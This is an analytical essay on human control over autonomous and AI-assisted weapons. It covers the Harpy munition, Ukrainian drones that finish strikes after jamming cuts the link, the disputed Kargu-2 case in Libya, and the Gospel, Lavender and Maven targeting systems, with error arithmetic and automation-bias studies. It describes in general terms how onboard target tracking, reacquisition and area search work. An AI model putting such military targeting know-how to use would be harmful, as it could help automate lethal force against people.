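*Operationalising human control*, an article by an ICRC legal adviser in Grounded Curiosity, describes three kinds of control over autonomous weapons. People can restrict the weapon's task, including its targets, area and time. They can control the environment, for instance by keeping civilians out. Or they can supervise the weapon and intervene. A crew that cannot contact Harpy after launch has to rely on the first two.

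Limiting the area works by reducing *N*. Suppose there is one other emitter for every 10 square kilometres, and all 10 hostile radars are near the centre. A circle with a radius of 25 km contains about 200 other emitters, and one with a radius of 80 km contains about 2,000. The larger circle therefore produces ten times as many false matches and no additional true ones. If the hostile radars were spread as evenly as the other emitters, a larger area would contain more of both, so the number of false matches would grow but their share would stay the same. A small area therefore helps most when the force already knows roughly where the enemy's radars are. Harpy's advantage is that it doesn't need this information, so it may be most useful to a commander when the radars' locations are unknown, which is also when its matches are least trustworthy.

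The length of the search matters for two reasons. First, a longer search gives the munition more chances to make a mistake. If it checks 200 other emitters every 10 minutes for 2.5 hours, and each check has an independent 1% chance of error, about 28 of the emitters will match falsely at least once. If the errors always occur on the same emitters, the number stays at 2. The real figure would probably be between the two.

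The second reason is that circumstances change while the munition is in the air. A radar crew may drive into a village, a ferry may enter the area, or the two sides may agree a ceasefire. The ICRC wants users to be able to monitor and deactivate an autonomous weapon. If they cannot, it wants the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup mechanism to deactivate it if that fails. Harpy destroys itself after an unsuccessful search, which limits how long it is dangerous, but this does not help a commander who learns of a ceasefire an hour after launch and cannot recall the munition. If the commander cannot intervene, the search should last no longer than the information used to plan it is likely to stay accurate.

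Limiting the type of target lowers *f*. If the enemy's radars had such distinctive signals that only 1 in 10,000 other emitters matched, 2,000 other emitters would produce an average of 0.2 false matches, and 2% of all matches would be false. A crew can also require a closer match, but the weapon will then miss some real targets. With 80% detection and a 0.1% false-match rate, 2,000 other emitters would give 8 true matches and 2 false ones.

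The ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. It gives the example of utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, which may look the same as trucks carrying fleeing civilians. If 10 such military trucks were in an area with 2,000 civilian trucks of the same model, a perfect shape-matching system would match all 2,010, more than 99% of them civilian. Recognizing the model more accurately would not help, because the trucks differ only in who is using them and for what.

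## Attack drones that finish the strike after the operator's link is lost

Harpy searches for a class of target with nobody watching, whereas most small attack drones in the Ukraine war rely on a pilot who sees the target through the drone's camera and steers into it by hand. Jamming often cuts the pilot's link before the drone arrives, so engineers have added software that can finish the attack alone. The simplest software only follows a target that the pilot has already chosen. Fairly small additions can let it choose the target itself, and someone watching from the ground would probably not notice the difference.

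### Why tracking moved on board

A first-person-view (FPV) drone sends live video to a pilot, who controls its tilt, turn and throttle by hand. The drone needs one radio link for the video and another for the commands. A jammer can break either link by transmitting a stronger signal on the same frequency.

In March 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a detailed account of how Ukraine has responded. She writes that Russia uses portable jammers to protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones with their own generators to disrupt much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones. Even without jamming, hills and buildings can block the signal, and a delay of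 two to three seconds makes a moving vehicle very hard to hit.

If a drone flying at 25 metres per second loses its link 250 metres from a truck, it needs 10 seconds to cover the remaining distance. A truck moving at 10 metres per second travels 100 metres in that time, so a drone that flew straight on would miss. To hit the truck, the drone has to keep correcting its own course because the pilot no longer can.

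A drone can replace its radio link with a fibre-optic cable that it unrolls behind it, which keeps the pilot in control until impact. According to War Room (2025), a US Army War College publication, both sides adopted such cables to get around jamming, and drones with AI targeting are the next phase. Onboard guidance is not the only way to counter jamming, but it is cheap and makes drones easier to fly. A module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, costs about $50 to $100. Ease of use matters to an army with fewer people than its opponent, and CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

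### One attack on a marked truck

The following attack is invented, but its steps come from CSIS's descriptions of The Fourth Law's module and of VGI-9, a widely used targeting system.

The pilot enters a PIN to activate the targeting function and flies towards a road behind Russian lines. The screen shows the signal-to-noise ratio. When jamming lowers it, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area. The drone has no target yet, so this gap in contact delays the attack but does not leave the drone to carry it out on its own.

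The picture returns on the far side. The pilot sees a truck 1 km ahead, checks it in an enlarged part of the image, decides that it is carrying military supplies, and flips a switch. A red square appears around the truck. One algorithm follows the truck from frame to frame, and another steers the drone toward it. A neural network, a program trained on examples, keeps redrawing the truck's outline as the view changes. The pilot can still adjust the aim slightly. When the drone is 250 metres from the truck, a jammer cuts the link. The drone keeps tracking the truck and hits it 10 seconds later.

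In this attack, the pilot identified and selected the truck. The software then took over tracking and steering to carry out the attack the pilot had ordered. It did roughly what the aircrew did in the earlier strike on a missile launcher, when they kept a laser on the target to guide the bomb. Sari writes that the law requires operators to verify a specific, preselected target before sending a weapon against it, which for this pilot means before flipping the switch.

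According to CSIS, humans keep the decision to engage, but a drone that locks on from outside jamming range proceeds "without a human in the loop". These statements are consistent because a person approves the strike before the drone carries out the last 10 seconds of it unsupervised.

The pilot's judgement may still be poor. Many FPV drones use analogue video, which is cheap and reliable but has low resolution, and the pilot may have only seconds to look. If the pilot selects the wrong truck, even a perfect tracker would guide the drone to it.

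### When following a choice becomes making one

Suppose the truck drives under trees after the link has failed. A simple tracker loses it, but a more capable one stores the truck's appearance, predicts where it will come out and locks on again, which engineers call reacquisition. If the truck is hidden for 6 seconds and can travel at up to 10 metres per second, it may be anywhere within 60 metres of where it disappeared. This hardly matters on an empty road, but if the truck is one of four within that distance that look alike to the software, the software has a one in four chance of picking the right one.

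The drone may hit a different truck from the one the pilot checked. This matters even if all four appear to be lawful targets in the same military convoy, because the duty to verify applies to the particular object under attack. One of the three unchecked trucks could be a farmer's lorry stuck in the convoy.

In another variation, the link fails before the pilot has marked a target. The drone is programmed to search the area and attack any truck it recognises, so its software selects the individual truck, much as Harpy selects a radar.

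| | Marked truck | Truck reacquired after it was hidden | Any truck in an area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | The pilot | The pilot at first; then software judges whether it is the same truck | Software, using a target profile that people supplied |
| Selecting, in the narrow sense | The pilot | The pilot, unless the software locks on to a different truck | Software |
| Attacking | The pilot orders it; software carries it out | The pilot orders it; software resumes it | Software starts it and carries it out |
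| Cancelling after the link fails | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The software starts to choose the target when more than one object could meet its criteria and nothing the pilot did singles one out. Losing the link doesn't determine who chooses, because a drone with a perfect video link could still choose among trucks by itself, and one with no link may be doing exactly what its pilot asked. When the software reacquires a target, who makes the choice depends on how many similar vehicles are nearby, so the same drone with the same software might follow the pilot's choice on one flight and replace it on the next.

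Better recognition software does not necessarily keep a drone on the target the pilot chose. If the target is a truck, a tracker that only matches a patch of pixels may drift onto something beside it by mistake, but it cannot identify trucks and so cannot search for another one. Software that recognises trucks can keep tracking the chosen truck through a turn or a change of light, but it can also switch to a different truck.

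An expert quoted in the Ukrainian article *Without GPS and constant communication* (UNN, September 2026) describes a case between reacquisition and open search. The operator guides the drone to the target's area, and if contact is lost, the drone searches for and identifies the target on its own. If "the target" means a launcher that someone saw in a particular yard, people have chosen it and the software only has to find it, but if it means any launcher, the software chooses the target. A rule that allowed drones to "find the target" after losing contact would have to specify which meaning applies.

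### What the operator can no longer cancel

In the hypothetical attack, the pilot marks the truck 40 seconds before impact and can, in principle, call off the strike until the link is lost 10 seconds before impact. During those last 10 seconds, a second drone overhead might show that the crew are surrendering or that the truck is an ambulance, but nobody can pass this on to the attacking drone. Wider jamming could cut the link as soon as the pilot marks the truck, leaving the pilot without control for the full 40 seconds.

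Like an artillery shell, a drone that has lost its operator's link cannot be called back. When the target is a truck the pilot has marked, the pilot saw it less than a minute before the drone hits it, so the facts have little time to change.

An area search weakens both of these points. The UNN expert considers a drone that flies 200 km on its own. At 150 km/h, the flight would take 80 minutes, and the person who launched the drone would not have seen its target. The expert warns that an error on the way could endanger civilians or the drone's own side's troops, and expects operators to remain necessary in the short and medium term.

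ARI, a US policy group, argued in an April 2026 paper that lost communications are the strongest military reason for autonomy, but also make mistakes most dangerous because nobody can recall the weapon. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defence. A pilot who sees a truck from 1 km away could have five seconds to decide before marking it. The requirement would effectively ban drones from finding and attacking a target after losing contact, unless a commander waived it.

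Designers can also limit the problem by programming the drone to abandon the attack if it loses the track, instead of looking for the truck again. That would waste some drones, and a commander short of drones might not accept it, but it would keep the drone from substituting a target that nobody had looked at.

### What Ukraine has fielded

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly describes the first kind of attack, in which a person marks the target. CSIS concluded in 2025 that AI had automated particular functions, such as recognising and tracking targets, but that these systems did not typically find, select and engage targets on their own. Bondar told Nover, in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that "killer robots" were not yet deployed in Ukraine. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone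 programmer in Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Jack" similarly calls the current stage "task-level autonomy" and lists tracking, assisted navigation, terminal guidance and visual locking.

Reports from 2026 suggest wider use but a similar division of work between pilot and software. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, writes that pilots still fly the drones by hand to the target area, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the final stretch. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* relays a Business Insider interview with Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment. He says that many drones have a target lock and that all systems now on the battlefield keep a human in the loop to a considerable degree. His example is the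 Hornet, a strike drone that communicates through a Starlink terminal. A steep dive can point its antenna away from the satellite, so the drone may lose its operator even without jamming.

Zhluktenko is well placed to know, but he serves in the army he is describing, and "to a considerable degree" allows for exceptions. One of the experts in the UNN article says that AI for selecting and recognising targets is visible practically every time Ukrainian units show drones striking Russian logistics at long range. This claim goes further than Zhluktenko's, but it seems to rest on videos that the units released, and a video of a drone diving onto a truck does not show whether a person or the software chose it.

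The most striking hit rates also come from CSIS, whose interviewees said that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, which makes them stronger evidence than a single manufacturer's claim. However, they are estimates from interviews, partly with people who make or use the systems, and not a count of flights. CSIS describes the improvement as three to four times, which fits a starting rate of about 20%, but from 10% it would be seven or eight times. Highly skilled pilots already hit with 30–50% of their drones, so the same technology would improve their results by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7.

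It is also unclear whether the 70–80% counts all drones launched or only those that locked onto a target. Suppose half of all drones get close enough for the pilot to mark a target, and 80% of the marked targets are hit. The success rate is then 80% per lock but only 40% per launch, because onboard tracking cannot help a drone that crashes on the way or never finds a target. CSIS's claim that a target now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine does not settle this, because it follows almost directly from the same percentages. A "hit" may also disable a tank without destroying it, since Ukrainian operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius".

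These systems were still rare in 2024, when Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones out of nearly 2 million, or about 0.5%. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (October 2026) describes their use as growing and discusses why jamming may be losing its effect. It also discusses decoys, which may become more important as jamming becomes less so. A good decoy can fool both a pilot and a program, but a pilot who still has a link may notice the mistake and turn the drone away.

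### What makers and officials claim

Some companies and officials describe more autonomy than this. ZIR System told CSIS that its module detects targets automatically, locks on from 1 km away, and can operate autonomously up to 3 km away. It also says users can upload missions to find and attack targets within a specified zone without communications, which would be an area search. The successful test that CSIS mentions, a three-mile flight that returned to its starting point without GPS, is evidence of navigation but not of good target selection. The module's software can recognise infantry, tanks and air-defence systems, as well as civilian cars and minivans. Not everything it recognises is a lawful target, so a great deal depends on which categories someone enables for a search.

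The Fourth Law distinguished more carefully between its products and its plans. In early 2025, its system for guiding a drone onto a marked target was already in serial production, while its automatic targeting was still being tested. The company hoped eventually to combine the two with automatic bomb release, so that a pilot would only have to launch the drone and mark a point on a map.

In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian airbases in trucks and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. The Ukrainian government said that some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along planned routes, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected their targets. If so, software made the final identification of the target. Planners had chosen the airfields and may have chosen individual parked aircraft, so the software's task could have been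 closer to finding a known target than to searching for any target. Satellite pictures of burnt-out bombers could confirm the hits but not how the drones were guided.

UNIAN quotes Ukraine's defence ministry as saying that the guidance system of a drone called LITAVR "identifies the target" and steers the drone until impact. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, which draws on the same Business Insider interview, says that the system identifies the *selected* target. "Selected" implies that a person has already chosen the target, which the ministry's wording leaves open.

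### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that a drone chose and attacked people by itself concerns an earlier war, in Libya. In 2020, forces of the Government of National Accord, with Turkish support, drove Khalifa Haftar's forces back from around Tripoli. The Government's weapons included the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone made by the Turkish company STM that dives onto its target. An operator can fly it manually, or it can steer itself using machine vision.

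The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) states that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down and remotely engaged supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It adds that the autonomous systems were programmed so that they could attack without a data link to an operator, and calls this in effect a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

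The Panel did not establish that a robot had hunted people on its own, although many news outlets took its report to mean that this had happened for the first time. The word "or" leaves open which weapons carried out which attacks, and the sentence about programming describes what the drones could do without a link, not whether they ever operated without one. The Panel also did not identify anyone whom a Kargu-2 had killed. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, likewise notes that the UN text does not say for certain that such systems killed people.

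A drone that keeps tracking a truck its pilot has marked would not need a data link either. Only the word "find" suggests that the Kargu-2 looked for targets itself, and the Panel did not explain what the drone had to find or whether a person had pointed it out first.

Rešlová's teaching case on the ICRC's website, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, presents the Panel's text alongside a 2021 article by James Vincent of The Verge. Vincent is careful about the main point, but he reads the Panel as saying that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" because of the drones. In the Panel's text, that sentence follows a reference to Pantsir air-defence systems, and the casualties it describes are losses of those systems. The passage is therefore even weaker evidence of autonomous killing than Vincent's summary suggests.

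The experts he interviewed disagreed about how much to infer. Zachary Kallenborn, a weapons analyst, thought the Panel "heavily implies" that the Kargu-2 used machine learning to pick its targets. STM had advertised that the drone's onboard algorithms could respond to vehicles and people. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that someone could use the drone autonomously but said that nobody knew whether they had. He added that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute any casualty to one weapon. McDonald's reading seems better, since an advertisement shows at most that a feature exists. After the UN report came out, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The denial is not much better evidence, because by then the company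 had a reason to play the feature down.

### Why outsiders can rarely tell

The Panel was monitoring an arms embargo, so it had to show that Turkey had sent the Kargu-2 to Libya, but not which mode a soldier had used. Its table of violations lists the drone only as a "loitering munition" identified on 27 May 2020, with Turkey responsible for the transfer. For another item, the Panel gives a confidence level above 80% based on pictures of wreckage. Investigators can identify a drone's model from wreckage, but two drones of the same model may have different software or settings.

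The pandemic also restricted travel by the Panel, which reached Libya only in late November 2020, months after the fighting around Tripoli. It based its account of the campaign on confidential military sources, UN mission reports, its own analysis, two published studies and social media. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* argues that, without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals, the Panel could not have known they were flying autonomously. The objection is fair, although one of the confidential sources might have had such data or have programmed the drones.

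Even intercepted signals might not have settled the matter. A drone can send video to a pilot while its software chooses the target, and one that has stopped transmitting may be attacking a target its pilot chose earlier. A drone on a fibre-optic cable needs no radio link, though its pilot may control it until it strikes. Kallenborn argues that a Kargu-2 flown autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Anews, a Turkish outlet, similarly noted in November 2026 that public information about autonomous weapons does not always establish how much people were involved in individual attacks.

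After the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, investigators could compare the crew's memories with tapes that recorded which buttons they had pressed. An attack drone, however, usually destroys its computer when it hits the target. To show whether the pilot or the software chose a truck as the target, an investigator would need the pilot's screen recording, the time someone marked the target, the time the link failed, and the software's settings on that flight. The force that launched the drone may have all of these, but it has little reason to hand them over, especially if they show that the software chose the wrong truck.

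## Gospel, Lavender and Maven: software that proposes targets to people

Harpy and a drone that searches for any truck both choose a target and then hit it. A decision-support system only informs or recommends a decision on the use of force, and people apply the force with other equipment. The best-known examples are Gospel, which proposes buildings to the Israeli military; Lavender, which rates how likely a person is to be a militant; and the Maven Smart System, which US forces use to detect objects and take them through the targeting chain. None of them is an autonomous weapon, but each does some of the identification and may leave little for the person who approves the strike to decide.

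### What goes in and what comes out

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings that the Israeli military believes militants use. Seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community described the system to +972 Magazine for its investigation *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023). They said it is based largely on AI and generates targets almost automatically, far faster than was previously possible. In a statement that month, quoted in an article archived by the AI Incident Database, the military acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". By mid-December Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), but that total does not show how many Gospel had proposed. Public accounts contain less about Gospel's data than about Lavender's.

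People decide what counts as a target before software searches for one. The officers told +972 that the military struck four kinds of target in Gaza: ordinary military sites, tunnels, the homes of suspected militants, and "power targets" such as high-rises and public buildings. Some said the military attacked power targets to put pressure on civilians. By the military's count, 1,329 of the first 2,687 targets were power targets. Software might correctly identify a Hamas office on the tenth floor of a tower, but that would not settle whether destroying the whole tower is lawful.

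According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, Lavender learns what known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have in common. It then searches for these features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rates almost everyone from 1 to 100. A 2021 book, which +972 attributes to the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200, describes a similar machine. The book's examples of suspicious features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

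A rating makes someone a target only once a threshold has been set. A senior officer, whom +972 calls B., said that the number of people flagged changed constantly with "where you set the bar". He also said that when targets ran short, the army attacked at a lower threshold. Whoever lowers the threshold makes one decision that may expose thousands of people to attack, without looking at any of them.

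A third Israeli program, "Where's Daddy?", followed the people Lavender had marked and alerted the army when they entered their family homes. It performed much of the fix and track steps.

Maven began in 2017 as a project to label objects in drone footage. The software company Palantir later built it into a much larger system. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, it combines data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. Recognition software draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another component recommends which aircraft or other platform should attack each target and which munition it should use.

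| System | Takes in | Produces | Who acts on the output | OODA stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gospel | Intelligence on sites in Gaza | Proposed buildings | Intelligence analysts, then commanders | Orient |
| Lavender | Surveillance data on residents | A rating for each person | Officers who set the threshold and approve targets | Orient |
| Where's Daddy? | Location data on marked people | An alert that someone is at home | Officers who arrange the strike | Observe |
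| Maven | Images, radar, signals and reports | Marked objects and suggested weapons | Targeting staff, then commanders | Observe and orient, and part of decide |

Maven goes furthest into the decide stage because it suggests one weapon for a target, which is level 4 on Parasuraman and colleagues' ten-level scale. Lavender formally stays within the orient stage, but once officers treat everyone above the threshold as approved, the rating and the threshold largely determine who is approved as a target.

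### Maven in the 2026 war with Iran

In March 2026 the US deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a program of record, with stable long-term funding, by the end of September. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report, called Maven the US military's primary AI operating system and said that US forces had carried out thousands of strikes on Iran in the previous three weeks.

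*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. He also said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a wider licence for the Marine Corps took effect on 1 October.

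Stanley's figure is an average of 342 targets struck a day. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency oversaw Maven until this year, said in March that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. That would be 24,000 a day, or 70 times the average number of targets struck. Whitworth was describing Maven's capacity rather than its use in Iran, but at that rate the software could easily produce more candidates than people can examine.

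Tom's Hardware also reports that a US Army corps with about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war. If 20 people had to examine 1,000 recommendations an hour, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation. If they examined 342 a day, with each person working a 12-hour shift, they would have 42 minutes for each. Review can therefore be careful even when the software is fast, depending on how many recommendations commanders want processed and how many people they assign to the work.

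None of these figures measures accuracy. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* notes that US senators have asked the defence secretary about civilian casualties in the war. ARI also writes that Anthropic's language model Claude is reportedly embedded in Maven and used to generate targets. A model that summarises reports for an officer could influence which objects look suspicious, but a casualty count would not reveal that influence.

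Whitworth also announced that by June 2026 Maven would start sending commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated", with "no human hands" involved in producing or distributing that particular product. SoylentNews, which carries his remarks, does not establish whether this happened on time. If it did, a commander might be the first person to examine a finding that an analyst would previously have checked.

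### What officers say about Lavender and what the military denies

The officers who spoke to +972 described only a cursory review of Lavender's targets. About two weeks into the war, they said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence or asking why the software had flagged someone. At its peak, Lavender had marked 37,000 people. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and only checked that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. He felt that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A strike still required an assessment of how many civilians it might kill.

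The mistakes the officers described followed from the method. Lavender flagged police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because their communications resembled those of militants. It also flagged people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. One source said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If so, the software had learned to treat some civilian patterns of communication as suspicious.

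The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies this account. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it was not a list of people eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike.

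Part of this disagreement may be between rules and practice, since the IDF described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. Both descriptions could be accurate. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) asks whether further analysis and vetting followed the machine's initial output. The IDF's denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. He was talking about the fighting in May 2021 and stressed that people take the final decisions, but ranking people in this way is still a prediction.

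Some of these claims are better supported than others. Four of the six officers gave the 37,000 figure. The 20 seconds is B.'s estimate of his own practice, and other officers may have taken longer. The 10% error rate comes from an internal check that nobody outside the military has seen. All six officers are anonymous, and Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their accounts. Yuval Abraham, who reported the story, explains in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that he wants at least three sources, and often four or five, when he has only testimony. The existence of a rating system therefore seems well supported, and a cursory review of junior suspects seems likely, but how common the 20-second check was remains uncertain.

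### How many wrong approvals get through

Suppose the software flags *N* people, a share *e* of them wrongly, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors. The number of wrong approvals is then *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*). For 37,000 people this gives:

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 5% wrongly flagged | 10% wrongly flagged | 20% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,850 | 3,700 | 7,400 |
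| 50% | 925 | 1,850 | 3,700 |
| 90% | 185 | 370 | 740 |
| 99% | 19 | 37 | 74 |

These figures show that a reviewer who catches half the errors helps as much as halving the software's error rate would, while one who catches none makes no difference, however many approvals they sign. The figures are not estimates of deaths, since the army did not necessarily strike everyone whom Lavender flagged.

Checking only a target's sex would catch very few of the errors. If one in 20 of the 3,700 wrongly flagged people were a woman, the check would remove 185 errors and leave 3,515. It would never catch a man wrongly flagged because he had been given a militant's old phone.

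The 10% figure is also less reliable than it looks. If the sample of "several hundred" was 300, a true error rate of 7% or 13% could easily have looked like 10% by chance. More importantly, the sample could measure accuracy only at the threshold then in use. Suppose 25,000 people score above that threshold and 10% of them are wrongly flagged. Lowering the threshold adds 12,000 people with weaker evidence against them, 30% of them wrongly flagged. The list now contains 6,100 errors, or 16%, but officers may still quote 10%.

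Despite the list's length, a large intelligence service could have reviewed it much more thoroughly than B. described. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, they take about 12,300 hours, which 50 analysts working eight hours a day could complete in a month. A full investigation of each person might take far longer, and some of the evidence would be out of date by the end. One officer defended the short checks on different grounds, saying that a junior militant did not justify the time.

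Better identification would have prevented only some of the harm. Two of +972's sources said that the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. People set those limits, and a perfectly accurate Lavender would not have changed them. If strikes on marked people killed one bystander each on average, and 10% of the targets were misidentified, ten bystanders would die for every misidentified target. The IDF says that it does not strike when the expected civilian harm is excessive, and that it assesses this individually for each target.

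### Experiments on automation bias

Officers might accept a machine's output because their superiors tell them to, because they are short of time, or because of automation bias. These causes are hard to separate through interviews, but experiments can isolate some of them.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. It was preregistered, meaning the researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answers. The researchers compared how readily people switched depending on the source of the advice, how competent that source was said to be, how hard the task was, and how much the participants knew about AI.

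People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, self-confidence and whether the adviser was described as highly competent also made a difference. The participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for mistakes, so the results may not apply to trained officers. If they do, a short introductory course could make new users more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. That would matter for Maven, which gained some 50,000 users in about eight months.

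*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments, with more than 500 people in total, on a decision closer to an attack. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then said from memory which kind an unmarked image was. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could then change their answer and decide whether to fire a missile. They changed their answer in most cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

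This is striking evidence that people defer under uncertainty, but the experiment was designed so that deferring would make their decisions worse. Deferring to a system that is right 90% of the time is more reasonable. Suppose Lavender flags a man as a militant, and 90% of such flags are correct. A reviewer whose judgement is right 70% of the time thinks he is a civilian. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he is a militant falls from 90% to about 79%, so the reviewer would be right more often by accepting the flag.

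However, a 21% chance that the man is a civilian may be far too high for an attack on his home, even if he is probably a militant. Reviewers told to reject the software's output only when it is probably wrong would approve such attacks. If the reviewer had better evidence and was right 95% of the time, their disagreement would reduce the probability that he is a militant to 32%.

ARI bases its proposed five-second minimum for decisions on experiments in which drivers take back control from an automated car. Drivers who have less than about three seconds cannot form even a basic picture of the road, and their understanding improves until about seven seconds. These results help estimate how quickly someone can notice a hazard, but an officer deciding whether a man belongs to an armed group has to read a file. B.'s 20 seconds is four times ARI's minimum, but ARI wants longer periods where there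 are many civilians or the target is ambiguous, and a case like Lavender's plainly would need one.

### Whether recommending a target is a critical function

Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. The IDF similarly describes its information systems as tools for analysts. On this view, a commander who relies on a recommendation still selects the target, just as one who relies on a scout's report does.

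Sari gives a legal reason to separate autonomous weapons from decision-support systems. The rules on weapons apply to an autonomous weapon, whereas a decision-support system only informs the people who use weapons. Calling Lavender a weapon would also make it hard to explain why a spreadsheet of suspects is not one. The law still covers the software, because the duty to verify a target applies whether the information came from a spy or a program.

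The opposing argument starts from orientation, which Boyd considered the most important part of his loop. A commander can choose only from the candidates that reach the screen, and every later check tends to start from the label "militant, 87". If the commander has no other evidence, the software has already largely determined the decision. A rule that covers only the final approval would therefore leave the most influential step unregulated.

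Analysts have always shaped orientation. In the launcher strike described earlier, the commander never saw the truck and relied on an analyst's opinion that it was a launcher. If influence were enough to make a function critical, every map and informant would be part of target selection. But the commander could ask the analyst how certain the identification was and what else the truck might be, whereas a rating of 87 comes without reasons. Software can also repeat one mistake across thousands of files in a day. However, a force can test a program on thousands of known cases before using it, which it can hardly do with an analyst.

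In *The End of the Loop*, Major Jason DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the phrase "human in the loop" hides this problem because it sets no standard for the quality of a person's involvement and doesn't cover what people do earlier in the process. It is also unclear which loop the phrase refers to. B., for example, was in the loop for approving a strike but almost absent from the loop that decided who was a militant. DiNapoli sees a gap in the rules on AI in target development, and wants the US military to require meaningful human control over developing targets as well as selecting and engaging them.

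The two sides are partly answering different questions. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because people decided to attack and flew the aircraft. But according to the officers, it identified the targets, and identification is a critical function whether a person or software performs it. How much Lavender also selected the targets depends on how many of its errors the reviewers catch. Reviewers who catch nearly all of them are selecting targets with its help. If they catch almost none, their approval is a formality, and the people who chose the training data and set the threshold have the most control over the outcome. People are still responsible in that case, but not necessarily those who approved the targets.

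Sari expects autonomous weapons to do only a few tasks near the end of the targeting process, because a headquarters has far more computing power and data than a munition can carry. Decision-support systems already do much of the rest, so restricting only the weapons would leave most of the automation in targeting untouched.

### Whether such software can improve checking

The same software could make targeting more careful. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that machine learning could in theory help analysts make much more accurate decisions by combining intelligence into a fuller picture of a possible target. An analyst with 20 reports on a building might miss the one that mentions a clinic on the ground floor, but fatigue would not affect a program that searched all of them. Maven's blue outlines serve a similar purpose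 when they mark a no-strike zone next to a possible target.

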